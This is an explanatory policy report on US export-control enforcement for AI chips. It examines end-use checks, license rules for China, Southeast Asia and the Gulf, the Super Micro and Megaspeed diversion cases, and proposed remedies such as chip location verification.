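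BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to monitor each verification until it closes and to report regularly to the head of enforcement. It objected to their finding that it "has not taken adequate action to enforce export controls" for China and Hong Kong, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It also attributed the weaknesses to the previous administration, although the audit period began in October 2019, during Donald Trump's first term.

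The auditors replied that they had set out to examine post-shipment verifications specifically, and that end-use checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers use exported goods as intended and don't divert them. BIS did not dispute the figures, but it is right that the wording is too broad, because the audit didn't assess BIS's criminal investigations or licensing decisions.

### AI chips sold to China under license

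In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export some advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before shipment to confirm their performance. The exporter must also show that the buyer has adequate security and screens its own customers, and sales to China can't exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

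The laboratory test identifies the chips before they are shipped, and the other conditions rely largely on information from the exporter and the buyer. None of the conditions provides for an American official to visit the Chinese data center. BIS would need an ordinary post-shipment verification, with MOFCOM's consent, to do that.

Licensed chips are easier to check than smuggled ones because BIS knows the declared buyer and location. The exporter should also have an End-User Statement, which BIS has long required for licensed computers bound for China, regardless of their value. If MOFCOM refuses a visit, BIS can apply the October 2022 policy and eventually add the buyer to the Entity List. By then, the buyer may have had the chips for many months, and the listing would restrict only later shipments.

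An officer who gets in should be able to confirm that the servers are there, but finding out what the servers are doing is harder. In a survey of BIS agents that GAO published in 2004, about two-thirds of the 26 respondents said they could easily assess compliance with license conditions on digital computers, but about three-quarters did not find this easy for information systems, including software. The survey long predates AI servers, but the same difficulty probably applies to a condition that bars military use, because officers would need logs or customer records to find out who has been running programs on the servers.

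BIS could make a post-shipment verification a condition of each chip license, but its record with such conditions is poor. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found in 2006 that BIS had approved five licenses for China with this condition and made none of the checks. GAO reported that BIS attached the condition to 903 of the 1,466 licenses it approved for semiconductor equipment and materials going to China between fiscal 2002 and 2007. Commerce would not let GAO publish how many of those checks took place, saying the figure could help violators work out what BIS inspects.

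## Finding diverted AI chips in Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Until November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia could usually buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without a US license. BIS had no application to examine, so its officers could only look for the chips after delivery. By contrast, exporters have needed licenses to sell these chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia since November 2023.

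### License rules by destination

BIS aimed its October 2022 chip controls at China. A year later it extended them to many other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporting the chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore required a license, but exporting them to a Singaporean-owned firm there did not.

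In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded the rule and added license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion.

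| Destination | November 2023 to November 18, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | No license, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country | License, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | License | License |

Exporters must now apply for a license before shipping AI servers to most buyers in the five countries. BIS can send an officer to the proposed data center, refuse the license or attach conditions, such as a requirement to admit inspectors. The rule also covers transfers within a country, so a resale from one Malaysian company to another may be a violation. But BIS made only 54 pre-license checks worldwide in fiscal 2025. Unless it makes many more, it will judge most of the new applications from documents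 alone.

Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption spares American cloud companies much paperwork, and US courts have jurisdiction over their parent companies, but BIS receives only a report of these sales and has no chance to stop them.

The rule also covers remote access, because a Chinese company can use chips it doesn't possess by renting computing power from a data center abroad. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule makes an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

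"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. Linked data centers count together. An operator that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive also needs a license if it goes over the threshold. Operators already over the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

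### The Super Micro inspection

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe an attempt to deceive the Commerce Department during an inspection of AI servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The company claimed to be the end user but allegedly sent many of the servers on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

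The indictment does not name the company or its country. If the company was in Malaysia or Singapore, its purchases probably needed no license, and the violation was sending the servers to China. The November 2026 rule would have required an application naming the company for each sale.

Prosecutors allege that conspirators prepared for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification in December 2025 by setting up non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. They also accuse Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

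It is not publicly known whether the officer believed Sun. The Justice Department called the replicas an "attempt to pass an inspection", which doesn't indicate whether the attempt succeeded. Its investigators later had surveillance footage of the preparations, but the department hasn't revealed when they got the footage or whether the visit led them to it. Investigators may already have suspected the company in December, since prosecutors filed charges only three months later.

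The check took place about seven months after the $510 million in shipments, too late to keep the servers out of China even if the officer saw through the replicas. Its value would be to prosecutors, because lying to a federal officer is evidence of guilt in a way that a forged invoice might not be. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including an obstruction charge that was not among the three charges in the March indictment. It is unclear whether the new charge concerns the inspection.

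Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was due to start in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. A trial might reveal what the officer saw and concluded.

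### What a visit can establish

An officer who gets into a data center can check whether the servers are there that day, how many there are, whether they are the ones the exporter shipped, and whether they work. Labels are weak evidence that a server is the one shipped. It is better to see the servers running and compare serial numbers read electronically from the chips with the exporter's records.

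At a large site, the officer can inspect a random sample of servers instead of every one. Suppose 5% of the servers on the delivery list are missing. If the officer picks 60 at random from the list and asks to see each one, the chance of picking at least one missing server is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This works only if the officer chooses the sample and can tell a real server from a replica.

Electricity provides a second test. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of these servers need up to about 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a company has imported far more servers than its data centers can power, the rest must be in storage or somewhere else.

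An end-use check doesn't show where the servers will be the following week or who is renting them, perhaps from another continent. A company that looks Singaporean may also have a parent company in China, and under the rules since 2023, that alone could make a sale illegal without a license.

### Megaspeed

All of these uncertainties arise with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, called it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company he said was owned by the Chinese government. In a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, he cited a *New York Times* report that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. The boxes alone prove little, because the chips could have been awaiting either installation or shipment elsewhere.

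Nvidia said that its visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no diversion, but US officials questioned whether Megaspeed's data centers had room for everything it had imported. Both could be right, because a visitor can find every server at one site in order without learning whether the other imported chips are accounted for. To settle the question, someone would have to count the chips at all the sites at about the same time and compare the total with the import records.

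The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement in November that Commerce had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents visited Megaspeed for an end-use check that month and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not disclose what the agents found, but by their account, existing suspicion led to the visit.

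Critics in Washington say that Commerce was too slow. Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Treasury, State and Defense had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited reports that Commerce had suspended its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, allowing Megaspeed to keep acquiring chips (*Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). Those reports are hard to reconcile with the joint statement, though Commerce may have stopped its own work when the Justice Department took over.

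In late November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, which means it will refuse licenses to supply them by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The listing came 17 months after the visit and does not help locate chips Megaspeed already has. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, The Straits Times reported in *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

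### Help from Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies to take them into account and prosecutes those that break Singaporean law while evading them. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes BIS's visit to Megaspeed on June 24, 2025 as "voluntary", although the US statement called it an "enforcement action".

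Singapore's police had already been investigating Megaspeed for four months over possible false declarations about server purchases. The ministry said it learned of US interest in the company only through the check, although the US Commerce Department had opened its own investigation the year before. The police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police needed foreign records to find out whether they had gone further. They asked Super Micro for information and got little. From September 2025, they then repeatedly asked the US authorities for help with the company, and say they got little there too. In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her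 role, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

In a separate group of cases, Singapore charged three people in February 2025 with fraud by false representation in buying servers, and a fourth in April 2026. By July it had also charged four companies and seized or frozen more than 56 million Singapore dollars in assets, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). It charged a fifth person and two more companies in November, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). The fraud offenses carry up to 20 years in prison. Fraud charges let Singapore punish lies told to a supplier without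 enforcing American law, but they are less useful against a buyer who breaks only the US rules and tells no lies in Singapore.

Malaysia takes the same position on unilateral controls, but since July 2025 it has required companies to get a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. Importing them still requires no permit, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The rule makes an undeclared shipment to China a Malaysian offense, which gives local customs officers a reason to act. It was not yet in force when servers allegedly went to China in April and May 2025, so it would not have covered any that passed through Malaysia.

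Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, re-exported any chips. Officials had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but MITI said these visits were routine monitoring and did not clear the company. BIS's favorable ratings should not be taken as clearing a company either.

Both governments have reasons to cooperate more. In the November 2026 rule, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Two days after BIS released the rule, Malaysia said that its data centers must comply with it (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia then urged them to cut links with the seven newly listed companies (Hürriyet Daily News, *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted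 firms*). But this was only advice, and Malaysia also has nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021 to protect.

### Licensed chips in the Gulf

The Gulf's largest chip buyers are state-backed companies with a few very large, well-known sites. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would operate data centers. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to protect US technology against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

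Commerce made these approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not spell them out in its announcement. It did not say how often US officials may visit, whether they can arrive without notice or whether they can see customer records. Companies and governments may have agreed on all of this in the licenses, which BIS generally keeps confidential. BIS's total of 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 covers every kind of good, so it does not show how many AI servers officers inspected in the Gulf.

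Physical diversion should be easier to detect in the Gulf than in Southeast Asia. BIS knows the buyer, the site and the approved number of chips, and an American company operating the site would risk a great deal by hiding that chips were missing. The sampling method described above also works well for a few thousand servers at one campus. Finding out who uses the servers is harder. The new limits on remote access apply in the Gulf too, and inspectors can't tell from a count of servers whether a tenant is acting for a company in China.

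### Proposed remedies

More officers would allow more pre-license checks, earlier visits and repeat visits. BIS's plan for 65 enforcement officials overseas would help most in countries to which AI chip exports now require a license, because an officer could inspect a data center before the servers leave the United States. But more staff would not give BIS any new right of entry, and a well-prepared buyer might pass inspection however many officers BIS has.

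Seller audits can draw on better information, because manufacturers know the serial numbers and repair the machines. Manufacturers can also stop deliveries at once. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list long before BIS put it on the Entity List. But sellers lose revenue when they find a problem, and in the Super Micro case the people accused of diversion included senior staff. Prosecutors allege that the accused got shipment holds lifted and undermined the company's audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. An auditor approved by BIS and not chosen by the sales department would be harder to influence.

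Data centers could report who is renting their chips, which is what visits are worst at establishing. The November 2026 rule already requires data centers to investigate their customers' ownership. Regular reports on large customers would let BIS compare the declared use with power consumption and sales records. However, reporting would add costs and expose confidential business information, and data centers could easily lie. A tenant can also hide its real owner from an honest data center.

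In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The bill still needed Senate approval. In its November rule, BIS instead used its existing power over the chips themselves. A clear statute would make it harder for a cloud company to challenge such controls in court.

Chips that report their location could be checked between visits. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of less than 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Hong Kong would take at least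 about 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can seem nearer only if somebody extracts its key.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled AI chips and make exporters report signs of diversion. Supporters see it as a cheap way to monitor far more chips than officers could visit. Nvidia has warned that back doors or remote off switches in chips would weaken security and damage trust in American technology. Location verification can work without either, but foreign customers may not believe that. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip.

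Location checks also can't identify a remote user, and a smuggler can avoid them by keeping a chip off the internet. But a chip that stops responding is a warning sign. If 500 servers at a Malaysian data center stopped responding in the same week, that would give an export compliance specialist a much better reason to send an officer there than an odd entry in a spreadsheet would.
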